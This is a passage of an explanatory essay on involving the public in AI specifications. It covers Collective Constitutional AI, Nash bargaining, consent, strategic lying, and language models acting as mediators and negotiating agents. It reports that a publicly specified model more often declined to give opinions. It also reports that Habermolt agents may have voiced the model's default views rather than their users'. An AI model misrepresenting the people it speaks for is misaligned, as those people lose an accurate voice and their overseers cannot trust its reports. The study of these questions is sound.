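In 2023 the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, and the AI company Anthropic used Polis to let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. Anthropic trains its Claude models with Constitutional AI, a method in which a written list of principles, the constitution, guides the model's behaviour. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of replacing the company's list with a public one.

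The sample consisted of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates and statements that were offensive, unclear or impossible to train a model on, leaving 275. Polis found two opinion groups.

The researchers ranked the statements by group consensus and worked down the list until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. The last statement they included scored 0.723. With two groups, a statement can score that high only if at least 72 per cent of each group agrees. They merged similar statements and rewrote them as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

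About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what the model should do rather than what it should avoid.

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitution:

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
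|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 ± 9.1 | 8 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 ± 8.9 | 22 ± 8.9 |

The Elo ratings come from people who compared the models' answers. A gap of 22 points means the higher-rated model wins about 53 per cent of the time. The researchers describe this difference as only just significant, so the abstract's claim of equivalent performance is slightly generous. The public model was less biased on all nine dimensions of a social bias test, including disability.

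The model trained on the public's principles was 2 to 3 percentage points worse at reflecting the political opinions of Americans, from the very conservative to the very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The public had asked for an impartial model, and such a model does not answer as a member of the public would. The result counts as a failure only if alignment with the public means sharing its opinions rather than following its instructions.

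*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) calls the result promising but points out that the process is a kind of majority rule. The group score partly answers this objection, since no statement could pass with the support of only one group. But a principle could still pass if about 15 per cent of each group did not agree with it, or if almost 28 per cent of one group did not agree and the other group was nearly unanimous.

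A more basic limitation is that participants voted on each principle separately. Most people can agree that a chatbot should be respectful and honest, but they are more likely to disagree about what it should do when an honest answer would offend someone. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. They found little conflict among participants partly because they asked about principles one at a time, and the process did not settle disputes like the one between the hospital's legal department and its administration.

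Laboratories have since used public input mainly as advice. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle on respecting disability rights that came from this experiment. In August 2025 OpenAI published a survey of more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave. It compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes the behaviour it wants, and adopted some of the suggested changes but not others. In both cases the company decided which results to use, so participants had less power than the writers' guild, whose consent the studios needed.

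### When everybody needs the same rule

Having several agreements works well when each group can follow its own without affecting the others. Friend 1 can drive alone while the other three share a car, although the four will no longer travel together. A chatbot company could likewise offer different settings to different users, at least for things like tone.

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the Dutch municipality could adopt different energy policies in areas where one group has a large majority. The method forms groups by opinion alone, so this works only if people with similar views happen to live near each other. Even if they do, a wind farm in one area is visible from the next. The researchers also suggest using the groups for targeted marketing and electoral campaigns, which would make residents easier to persuade without giving them more say.

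If groups in a hospital made separate agreements on patient records, the agreements would soon conflict. When a nurse's group favours wide access and her patient's group favours strict privacy, somebody has to decide whose rule applies to the patient's file. The hospital could follow the patient's group, but emergency staff would then need to look up each patient's rule before opening a record. This might be acceptable for a few simple options, such as whether relatives may receive information, but it would be dangerous for access to allergy lists.

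If the groups must share a single rule, they could bargain over it or average their agreements. Averaging requires them to decide how much each group counts. If friend 1's agreement of 7 and the other three friends' agreement of 2.5 count equally, the average is 4.75. If each agreement counts in proportion to its members, the average is about 3.6. Both averages are closer to friend 1's 7 than the 3.05 that the four would have reached together, so friend 1 gains influence over the common rule by first refusing to join the others.

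## Bargaining power, exclusion and misreported preferences

Friend 1 could hold out because driving alone was a good alternative to sharing a car. A friend without a car would have had to accept whatever the others decided. Differences like this can make an agreement unfair even if everyone follows the procedure. An agreement can also go wrong if it leaves out people it affects or if some parties lie about what they want.

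### How a good alternative leads to a better deal

In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), the mathematician John Nash asked which agreement two rational parties should reach. His answer, the *Nash bargaining solution*, is the agreement that maximises

`(u1 − d1) × (u2 − d2)`

Here `u1` and `u2` are the parties' scores for the agreement, and `d1` and `d2` are their scores for the disagreement outcome. An agreement counts only if it leaves neither party below its disagreement score.

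Nash derived the formula from four conditions. The agreement must be Pareto-efficient. Parties in identical positions must get the same. Changing the units or the zero point of one party's scores must not change the agreement. Removing options that the parties would not have chosen must not change it either. If the parties can mix options, for example by tossing a coin between two of them, only this formula meets all four conditions.

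The third condition is useful in the hospital because the parties' scores are not comparable. Access for one officer leaves the agency 4 points and the legal department 1 point above their disagreement scores, so the product is 4 × 1 = 4. Adding the ten-day wait leaves each party 1 point above, so the product is 1 × 1 = 1. Access without the wait has the higher product and is therefore the formula's solution.

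To see how the disagreement outcome affects the result, suppose two parties are dividing 10 units of benefit. If both get 0 without a deal, the formula gives them 5 each. If the first party would get 4 without a deal, the formula maximises `(x − 4) × (10 − x)`, which gives 7 to the first party and 3 to the second. The first party gets its 4 units plus half of the remaining 6. In general, its share is

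`5 + (d1 − d2) / 2`

Economists have also proposed a formula that gives both parties the same gain over the disagreement outcome, and another that gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. In this example, both formulas also give 7 and 3, because they start from the same disagreement outcome.

Only the difference between `d1` and `d2` matters here, so a party can gain as much by worsening the other's alternative as by improving its own. Nash (1953) extended his theory to such threats in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*. Suppose the first party threatens to do something that would lower its own disagreement score by 1, to 3, and the other party's by 2, to −2. The first party's share then rises from 7 to 7.5. If the other party believes the threat, the first never has to carry it out.

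Fear of losing the deal also reduces a party's share. Suppose both parties get nothing without a deal, but the second is more cautious about risk, so its score is the square root of the units it receives. The formula then gives it only 3.33 of the 10 units. People who badly need an agreement may be in this position.

Suppose a social media platform wants to use private messages to train a recommender system. With safeguards that the users help to design, the project is worth 10 units. If the platform needs the users' consent, each side gets 5 with a deal and 0 without one. If it can launch without consent, which would gain it 4 and leave the users no worse off, a deal gives the platform 7 and the users 3.

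The users can even end up worse off than if the platform had never thought of the project. Suppose that if the platform launched alone, it would gain 9 units and the users would lose 3. The formula then gives the platform 11 and the users −1. The agreement is efficient, and both sides prefer it to the platform launching alone.

A defender of the formula could reply that it only describes the situation, and that no procedure will persuade the platform to accept less than 9 while it is free to launch. This is mostly right, although in experiments some pairs settle where the formula predicts and others choose a simpler division. But a program that computes the Nash solution is not a neutral mediator, because it builds whatever advantages the parties have outside the negotiation into the result.

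### Who gets consulted, and about what

The users in this example at least take part. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) examined how much influence people have in projects described as participatory. They coded 80 research papers that reported using participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

| What the project did | Projects out of 80 |
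|---|---|
| Let stakeholders influence the user interface | 80 |
| Involved stakeholders in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let stakeholders influence the model, such as its features or decision thresholds | 8 |
| Let stakeholders rule out AI as a solution | 0 |
| Had project leads choose the participants | 74 |
| Involved community stakeholders throughout | 3 |

The zero partly reflects how the researchers chose the papers. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system. The other figures are harder to explain this way, although they come from published research and may not hold for commercial products.

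Most of the interviewees wanted to do more but lacked the time, money or authority. One from industry said that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and considered this better than nothing. Another, who worked on allocating resources, had started with the people easiest to contact and left out those the system was supposed to benefit. Delgado and colleagues warn that token participation can be worse than none, because it can replace a process that would have given people real influence.

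*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogues 131 AI projects with a documented way for affected people or frontline staff to influence decisions. They took part in defining the problem in 85 projects and in governance in 72, but in training the model in only 16 and in developing it in 9. Because the catalogue includes only projects with evidence of influence, it can't be used to estimate how common such influence is. Even in these projects, though, people seldom seem to have a say in how the model itself works.

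Public bodies can also consult the wrong people. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a program to score families for the risk of child maltreatment when someone calls its hotline. The county reported seeking "input from the community", including at six meetings about the project. Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, found that the stakeholders named in the official evaluation were staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. None of the official documents Pandey and Saxena examined lists the families scored by the program as participants.

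Pandey and Saxena think such processes filter out the most fundamental objections. An official can easily record and respond to a worry about data security, but the objection that the program treats poverty as a sign of danger challenges the whole project, and feedback forms have no field for it. They base this on a close reading of 22 documents from three cases that they selected to illustrate the argument. The documents show what officials recorded, which may be less than what they heard.

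Open consultations also reach few people. *Lost in Translation* (2025) reports that government consultations on AI attracted 510 comments in Australia, 326 in the United States and 73 in Colombia. None of the three governments publicised its consultation widely.

### Should stakeholders determine the specification?

Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) argue in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* that designers cannot make up for low participation by learning what people want from their behaviour. Preference learning treats an unclear value as an unknown quantity that more data will reveal, but sometimes no answer exists yet. For example, a hospital may need to define when a patient's condition becomes an emergency that justifies opening her file. More observations of nurses and patients will show where various people draw the line, but someone still has to decide where the hospital should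 draw it.

Dobbe and colleagues build on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of *parity*. Two options are on a par if neither is better and they are not equally good, as with a treatment that protects a patient's memory and another that protects her ability to walk. Chang calls a choice between such options a hard choice. They apply the idea to groups, whose members also differ in their interests and power. An engineer who settles a hard choice by picking an objective function makes a political decision for everyone else.

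They therefore want developers to create channels through which stakeholders can "actively determine, rather than passively accept" the specification. These channels should be open at four stages:

- When people *define the problem*, they decide whom the system should serve, who takes part, and how to settle disagreements.
- When developers *choose what the model represents*, stakeholders can challenge the choice of data. If they still cannot agree, not building the system should remain an option.
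- When developers *optimise and test* the system, they check whether it works in practice as well as whether it meets its written requirements.
- After *launch*, people need both exit and voice. Exit means they can leave without suffering for it, and voice means their proposals get a serious hearing.

Exit and voice support each other. If many users can easily move to another service, launching a system without their consent becomes less profitable, so the platform has more reason to listen to them. If they have nowhere else to go, as with a dominant platform or the only hospital in town, they depend on voice.

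Dobbe and colleagues acknowledge a tension between including enough people and reaching a decision, but they do not resolve it, and they have not tested their framework on a real project. Deciding not to build a system can also disadvantage some people. If one group's objections stop a system that would warn emergency physicians about allergies, other patients lose that protection. Stakeholders who can determine the specification still need a rule for resolving disagreements.

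### What makes consent valid

One possible rule is that an action requires the consent of everyone it may harm. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, considers this the ideal for software agents. For example, an agent should make sure that Alice and her friends all consent before it posts a photo of them. Consent can make an otherwise wrongful act legitimate, as when it distinguishes borrowing from stealing.

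Singh lists conditions for valid consent. The right-hand column applies them to a user who clicks "I accept" on a platform's terms.

| Condition | The click |
|---|---|
| Others can observe the consent | Yes |
| Nobody coerces the person | Doubtful if she needs the service for work |
| Her relevant beliefs are true and complete | Rarely, since she can't foresee how the platform will combine her data |
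| She is mentally fit, intends to consent and pays attention | Often she doesn't read the terms |
| She meets legal criteria, such as a minimum age | The platform may not know |
| The other party does not have her in its power | Doubtful if she can't negotiate the terms |
| The other party does not mislead her | Depends on the wording |

Many privacy practices require little more than a user's click to agree. Under a doctrine called *notice and choice*, dating back to the 1960s, a company respects people's privacy if it tells them what it does with their data and asks them to agree. Singh objects that people accept such terms because the terms are complicated and non-negotiable.

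Tacit consent is weaker still. John Locke argued that people consent to a government's laws by living in its territory. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin objected that this makes consent empty, because it binds people who never agreed in the same way as those who did. The "Not me!" button in the protocol for online games has a similar problem.

The condition about power is the hardest to apply. The platform's users accepted a loss of 1 to avoid a loss of 3. Even if they understood the offer perfectly and paid full attention, it is unclear whether they consented. Singh asks whether consent obtained from a desperate person is right, but leaves the answer to future research. If every imbalance of power made consent invalid, hardly any employment contract would survive, but the condition would be pointless if no imbalance did. A program would therefore need a threshold, and the parties would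 probably disagree about where to set it.

### The case against seeking consensus

Some political theorists object to treating agreement as the goal. Chantal Mouffe argues that conflict between values is a permanent part of politics, and that every consensus reflects somebody's power and excludes somebody's view. In her "agonistic" model of democracy, opponents keep disagreeing but recognise each other's right to fight for their positions. Kate Crawford has endorsed this model as an ideal for designing algorithms. Mireille Hildebrandt goes further and calls for "agonistic machine learning", which would treat the human self as something no program can fully compute.

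In the hospital example, the objection is that a signed specification makes the dispute look settled. A nurse who reads that officers may see a file "as agreed by all stakeholders" does not learn that the legal department thought this was wrong, or that nobody asked the patients.

One reply is that a compromise does not require consensus. The legal department can accept a rule because it expects to lose in court, and still say the rule is bad. Another reply, from John Dryzek and Simon Niemeyer in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals* (2006), is that people can agree on which values are legitimate and which options are worth discussing while still disagreeing about what to choose. The agency might come to accept that patients' privacy is a serious concern without giving it more weight than security.

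A third reply is practical, since a physician treating a patient needs to know which rule applies today. Dobbe and colleagues also consider it an open question whether refusal alone can lead to a fairer society. Endless conflict is also a burden, mainly on people who campaign in their free time. Tawana Petty, who spent years organising against facial recognition in Detroit, described herself as "beyond exhausted".

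These replies justify making decisions, but not hiding the disagreement behind them. A specification could name the parties who objected to each norm and give their reasons. This would take little effort and help anyone who wants to challenge the norm later.

### What parties gain by lying

So far, the parties have told the truth about what they want. Suppose three parties are deciding how many years a hospital should keep the log of who opened each file. They want 2, 4 and 6 years. The hospital adopts the mean of their answers, which is 4 if they all answer truthfully. If the third party says 10 instead of 6, the mean rises to 5.33, which is closer to the 6 years it wants.

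With the median, the result stays at 4. The third party could change it only by naming a number below 4, which would move the result further away from 6. Nobody gains by lying under this rule as long as each party has one favourite number and likes other numbers less the further they are from it in either direction.

The egalitarian rule that Lera-Leri and colleagues tested does worst in this example. If the third party says 10, it gets the 6 it wanted, because the result is the midpoint of 2 and 10. So a rule meant to protect the worst-off party can reward the party that exaggerates most.

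If all three parties exaggerate under the mean, the result may stay the same. Suppose the allowed answers run from 0 to 10. The first party says 0, the third says 10, and the second says 2 to balance them. The mean is still 4, but none of the answers is true, so they would mislead a mediator who used them to look for trades on other issues.

Parties can also lie about their alternatives. When two parties divide 10 units and neither has an alternative, a party that falsely claims one worth 4 gets 7 units instead of 5. If both claim alternatives worth 6, no division satisfies them, and the program reports that no deal is possible even though both would gain from one.

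### What the impossibility theorems say

Could a cleverer procedure make honesty the best strategy for everybody? Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that it generally can't. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies to any rule that chooses one option from people's rankings, provided that

- at least three options can win,
- people may rank the options in any order, and
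- the rule does not involve chance.

Any such rule either sometimes lets a person gain by misreporting their ranking or makes one person a dictator, meaning that the winner is always that person's favourite among the options that can win.

Suppose nine committee members vote on government access to records. Four want access for the whole agency, three want access for one officer, and two want no access but would accept one officer as their second choice. If all vote honestly, the whole agency gets access. If the last two pretend to favour access for one officer, that option wins by five votes to four, and they get their second choice instead of their last.

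The theorem does not apply to a vote between two options, where majority rule gives nobody a reason to lie. It does not apply to the median either, because in that case the parties' preferences follow a restricted pattern. But a specification with many linked norms rarely fits on a single scale. The theorem also does not establish how often lying will succeed. The two committee members needed a good idea of how the others would vote, which would be harder to get with 1,000 voters.

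The problem remains when parties exchange offers, because Gibbard proved a more general result that covers procedures with several moves. Under the same conditions, unless one party dictates the outcome, some party will sometimes have no strategy that is best whatever the others do. So parties have a reason to guess what the others will do and to hide their own intentions.

The second theorem, which Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite published in 1983, is about trade. Suppose a hospital could sell a set of anonymised records to a company. Only the hospital knows the lowest price it would accept, and only the company knows the highest price it would pay. The theorem makes these assumptions:

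- The two amounts are independent of each other. Each can fall anywhere within a known range.
- The ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance whether a sale makes sense.
- Both parties care only about their expected profit.

Under these conditions, no procedure can guarantee a sale whenever the company values the records more than the hospital does, if participation is voluntary, no outside money comes in, and each party does best by reporting honestly when it expects the other to be honest. The hospital has a reason to overstate the lowest price it would accept, and the company has a reason to understate the highest price it would pay, so some worthwhile sales fail.

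The loss can be moderate. Suppose both amounts are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. The best procedure then completes a sale only if the company's amount exceeds the hospital's by at least 25. Sales take place in about 28 per cent of cases instead of 50 per cent, but the missed sales are the least valuable, so the procedure still captures about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

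Most of the hospital's disputes are not sales, so this theorem does not directly apply to them. It also does not rule out efficient trade under other conditions. For example, Peter Cramton, Robert Gibbons and Paul Klemperer showed in 1987 that partners who own roughly equal shares of something can find a procedure that always gives it to the partner who values it most. How well a negotiation works can therefore depend on who holds the rights at the start.

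### Changing the terms of the negotiation

*Veto rights* address power most directly. If the platform may not launch without its users' consent, both sides get 0 without a deal, and the Nash solution moves from 11 and −1 to 5 each. But a veto helps whoever holds it, including a party that wants to block a good change or demand payment for allowing it. If every user had a separate veto, any one of them could block a launch, so the users need to exercise it together.

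Exceptions can also weaken a veto. Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without the city council's approval, and the council renewed it in 2020 despite sustained opposition at public hearings. After years of campaigning, a 2021 ordinance required a hearing and a council vote before the police could adopt new surveillance technology. But according to Pandey and Saxena, it exempted "exigent circumstances" and let the police decide what those were. The party that a veto is supposed to restrain should not decide when the veto applies.

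*Representatives* can speak for people who are absent, but Delgado and colleagues found projects that used poor substitutes. Teachers stood in for children, actors stood in for patients, and technology companies asked employees from a particular background to speak for everyone who shared it. Some projects trained a model on people's choices and used it to cast their votes. Such a model can go out of date quickly. In one project, many participants had changed their priorities by the end of the session in which they trained the model.

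Representatives are more credible if the people they represent can choose and dismiss them, as union members can. This is possible for the platform's users and for patients with long-term illnesses, who often have associations. Someone who will arrive at the hospital unconscious next year can't choose a representative in advance. An appointed advocate is better than nobody in that case, but the hospital should not appoint the advocate.

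*Outside funding* can make formal rights usable. Oakland, California, has one of the stronger surveillance technology laws in the United States, which requires the city council to consider a privacy commission's advice before approving a purchase. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit alleged that the city had withheld documents they had requested. A few paid analysts might have helped them more than another seat on the commission. The Norwegian metalworkers' union likewise needed public research money to develop its own position on new machines.

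Funding makes groups dependent on the funder, who can favour agreeable groups or stop paying. It also does little about lying, except that an outside subsidy can in principle cover the shortfall in the Myerson–Satterthwaite case. A government would need a good reason to pay for a company's data purchase, however.

Audits work best on claims about facts, such as whether the platform has a working product that it could launch alone, or whether the agency could get a court order. Checking these claims limits what parties can gain by inventing alternatives to an agreement. Auditors can't verify how much a party values something, such as whether a patient's weight on privacy is 0.6 or 0.3.

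Audits can also cover the consultation. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) notes that frameworks for governing AI rarely provide a way to tie what communities say to changes in the system, and proposes a "participation ledger" to record their contributions and influence. Pandey and Saxena's findings suggest a risk that officials will hold meetings and collect comments just to satisfy auditors who count them. A more useful ledger would list the demands that officials rejected, including demands not to build the system, and record who rejected each one and why.

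A *default that favours the weaker side* protects people who never turn up to negotiate. For example, the law could deny the agency access to patients' files unless it reaches an agreement with the patients' representatives. The agency would then have to offer something in return for access. The choice of default needs care, because the side it favours has a reason to stall. A default of no access would be dangerous for allergy lists, which physicians need even if the negotiations fail.

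The protection also depends on how easily people can give it up. If the platform needs permission to use private messages, but can make each user click a button granting it before she sees her friends' photos, most users will probably click. The platform would then have its users' consent without negotiating with anyone. A law that let only an elected users' association waive the default would make this harder, but users who would gladly share their messages would have to wait for the association to agree.

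## Language models as mediators and negotiators

A users' association can bargain for its members only if it knows what they want, and finding this out takes a lot of work with the methods described so far. Nova needs a hand-built ontology, Jiminy needs norms in a fixed vocabulary, and programs that learn value systems may need hundreds of comparisons from each person. Language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can work from ordinary sentences. A patient can write "my sister may know I'm in hospital, but not why", and a model can draft a rule from it even if nobody has defined terms for sisters or diagnoses in advance.

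Researchers have used language models to mediate between people and to represent them in negotiations, and have had models bargain with each other over rules of their own.

### What plain language leaves open

*Full-Stack Alignment* warns that a value written as plain text gives a model little reliable guidance. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers helps the student pass, and refusing helps the student learn. Either response could count as helpful, so the model falls back on patterns in its training data and may respond differently next time. If this happened in Nova, an engineer could look up the ontology entry that produced the result.

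People also tend to write slogans. "Family values" may stand for a considered view about child welfare, or it may just show which political side the writer is on. A conversation with a model can clear this up, but the user may accept a value the model suggested, and the transcript won't show whether they would have named it themselves.

One response is to ask people what they pay attention to when they make a difficult choice. In Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues, a language model interviews people about questions such as how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Some participants first wanted it to quote the Bible. On reflection, they cared whether the girl could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether someone who moved from one such value to another would become wiser.

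In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent considered the process and its result fair, even if their own value did not win. This is encouraging because the participants were real people. But they were judging a method for choosing values, and people who accept a value such as access to mentors can still disagree a lot about what the chatbot should write.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known test of a language model as a mediator comes from Google DeepMind. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, described a system that they named the Habermas Machine after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. It works with small groups:

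1. Each participant writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32 of them.
3. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The program holds a simulated election with these predicted rankings and shows the group the most successful drafts.
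5. The participants rank these drafts themselves and write critiques of the winner.
6. The program drafts revised statements from the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and selects among them in the same way. The participants rank them and then choose between the original winner and the revised one.

This takes about 15 minutes for each question. To count the rankings, the program can use the *Schulze method*, which compares the statements in pairs. One statement beats another if more people rank it higher than lower, and a statement that beats all the others wins. Sometimes no statement beats all the others, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then in effect ignores the narrowest of the three majorities.

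Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, explain that an earlier version of the Habermas Machine added up how strongly people would agree with each statement, which made it more vulnerable to participants who exaggerated their feelings. The Schulze method counts only the order in which each person is predicted to rank the statements, so claiming to hate a statement has no more effect than disliking it. Participants can still try to shift their predicted ranking by writing a more extreme opinion than they hold. When the researchers removed parts of the system to test their importance, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed, so the system depends on aggregation at least as much as on good writing.

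The study's 5,734 human participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. The advantage was modest. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports that a little over 56 per cent preferred the AI's statements. The AI took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes. The groups were less divided after the process. The researchers found similar results in a virtual citizens' assembly with a representative sample of the UK population, but they were again testing their own system.

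The first statements weighted majority and minority opinions in proportion to the number of people who held them. The revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. Some people will welcome this as protection for the minority, but it could also reward participants who exaggerate their critiques.

Several critics object to the aim of the system rather than its performance. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe argues that Habermas never considered consensus the goal of deliberation. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing training data and a method for counting votes already means taking a view on what deliberation is for. This is the same problem as choosing `p` when averaging value systems. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that participants cannot talk to each other directly. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*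 similarly argues that AI should support the human relationships in deliberation.

How much the lack of direct conversation matters depends on what the group needs. If a hospital wants to know which rules its staff could accept, hearing from hundreds of people may be worth giving up direct conversation. The lack matters more if the emergency physicians and the lawyers have to work together afterwards, because neither group will have had to answer the other's questions. The participants also agreed only on the wording of a statement that did not oblige anyone to do anything, so they had less reason to hold out than parties to a binding specification would have.

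### When a mediator should step in

The Habermas Machine produces statements at fixed points, but a human mediator has to notice when a discussion is going wrong and decide whether to interrupt. *PROMEDIATE* (Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models can do this. It used six cases from teaching materials by Harvard Law School's Program on Negotiation, including one in which a drug company and a health insurer negotiate a contract for a new drug. The model Claude Sonnet 4 played every party, with instructions on how that party ranked the options for each topic.

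The study compared two mediators with no mediator. The *generic* mediator had simple prompts about when and how to intervene. The *social* mediator looked for four kinds of trouble: different understandings of an issue, negative emotions, errors in reasoning and poor communication. If the trouble seemed urgent enough, it considered three strategies and used the one it rated highest.

Another model, GPT-4.1, estimated each party's attitude to each topic from the conversation and scored how far each pair of parties agreed. The researchers then calculated five measures:

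- *Consensus change* is the average agreement in the last ten turns minus the average in the first ten.
- *Topic-level efficiency* is the change in agreement on a topic divided by the number of turns that mention it.
- *Response latency* is how long the mediator takes to intervene after agreement drops.
- *Mediator effectiveness* compares the trend in agreement over the five turns after an intervention with the trend over the five turns before it.
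- *Mediator intelligence* is GPT-4.1's rating, from 1 to 5, of how well an intervention deals with the four kinds of trouble.

The next table shows the consensus change for parties with different styles of negotiating. Each figure is an average of 30 conversations.

| Style of the parties | No mediator | Generic mediator | Social mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 18.7% | 20.1% | 22.6% |
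| Avoiding difficult topics | 17.5% | 14.3% | 13.3% |
| No particular style | 11.4% | 10.9% | 11.4% |
| Competing | 6.8% | 7.0% | 10.7% |

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the social mediator's lead over the generic one was largest with competing parties. Compared with no mediator, the social mediator helped accommodating parties as much as competing ones. It made no difference to parties without a particular style, and parties who avoided difficult topics reached more agreement without any mediator. Averaged over all four styles, consensus rose by 14.5 per cent with the social mediator and 13.6 per cent with no mediator. Each figure is based on so few conversations that this difference could easily be chance.

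Intervening quickly did not always help either. In a separate comparison on one case, the fastest model, Claude Sonnet 4, produced a consensus change of 4.7 per cent, while the slowest, o4-mini, produced one of 9.3 per cent.

Interventions that GPT-4.1 rated as more intelligent were no more effective than others, with a correlation of 0.01 between the two measures. Liu and colleagues suggest that stubborn parties reject even good advice, and that a good mediator may bring hidden disagreements into the open, which lowers agreement at first. Both explanations are plausible, but it is also possible that the ratings do not measure useful mediation. Human annotators gave the same rating of low, medium or high as GPT-4.1 in 90 per cent of cases, so people and GPT-4.1 have similar ideas of what good mediation looks like, but both could be wrong about what works.

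### Agents that bargain for people

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 test in which agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. Anthropic's model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each had a budget of $100. The agents then advertised and haggled in a chat channel without consulting the employees again. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods, including a snowboard that went to someone who already owned the same model.

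To test whether a stronger model would do better, the researchers ran the market three more times without exchanging any goods. In two of these runs, each employee had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. People with Opus completed about two more deals. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65.

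The employees did not notice the difference. They rated deals by both models as almost perfectly fair, averaging 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale where 4 is the midpoint. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 preferred what Haiku did, a split that chance could easily produce.

This was a friendly market among volunteers who work for the company that makes the models, and little money was at stake. Still, it suggests that people may not complain about a weak representative, because they never see the deal a stronger one would have made. The problem may be worse for norms than for bicycles, because a buyer can compare a bicycle's price with other prices, but a patient has no similar way to judge a clause on access to her records.

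Simulations also find that stronger models get better terms. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), which simulates consumer purchases, the seller's choice of model affected the outcome much more than the buyer's, whereas in Anthropic's market the two effects were about the same size.

A stronger model can also increase the joint gains from a negotiation. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) simulated supply-chain bargaining with nine models, which reached agreement in 98.9 per cent of cases. The strongest group of models achieved 98.9 per cent of the possible joint gains, and the weakest group 91.0 per cent. But the models took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 for a theoretical benchmark.

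#### Following instructions and using an advantage

Some of Anthropic's employees asked their agents to be nice to colleagues, and others told theirs to bargain hard. Goods sold for about $6 more when the seller had given aggressive instructions, but almost all of this difference came from the higher asking prices those sellers had named in their interviews. Aggressive instructions to buyers' agents had no significant effect. The agents followed instructions about style, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck. Someone who wants better terms may therefore benefit more from giving the agent a definite limit than from telling it to be tough.

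Agents also seem poor at using a strong position. Under the Nash bargaining solution, a party with a good alternative to a deal should get more. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied the alternatives and time pressure in simulated sales and found that the models mostly ignored both. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and the models tended to concede more when they were strong than when they were weak. If a dominant platform used such an agent to bargain with its users, the users could benefit. A hospital with a strong legal case might lose its advantage by using one.

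Good agreements often depend on trading one issue for another, as the Hollywood writers and studios did. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents in simulated negotiations often worked out early what the other side cared about but did not reliably use this to propose such trades. Telling the agents the other side's preferences improved the agreements only slightly and did not reliably help the side that had the information. Asking the agents only what the other side wanted would not have revealed this weakness.

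### Agents that give people's opinions

It is harder to tell whether an agent has represented someone well when the agent is stating that person's opinion. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) studied this on a public website where agents debate for their users. An agent interviews its user, stores what it learns in a text called its memory, and can then join debates while the user is away. In each debate, it writes an opinion, ranks the proposed group statements and may add one of its own. The site uses the Schulze method to combine the rankings. At the time of the study, the site had 159 agents, 140 debates and 2,404 opinions.

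Agents wrote opinions that were more alike when they worked from memory than when they first interviewed the user about the topic. The average similarity between opinions in the same debate was 0.745 from memory and 0.649 after an interview, where 1 is the maximum. In one debate, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Agents with longer memories did not write more distinctive opinions.

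Low and colleagues suspect that the models' output partly reflected their default position on the topic. If so, apparent broad agreement in a large debate could mostly reflect what language models tend to write. The evidence for this is indirect, because only 33 opinions followed a topic interview and nobody asked all the users whether their agents had represented them correctly.

Users can correct their agents at any time, but only 8 of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through one of the site's own agents had ever revised one. The others may have been satisfied or may never have looked. As with the "Not me!" button in online games, the procedure treats both groups as agreeing. Correcting an agent's memory changes only what it writes from then on, so users have to find and fix its earlier opinions one by one.

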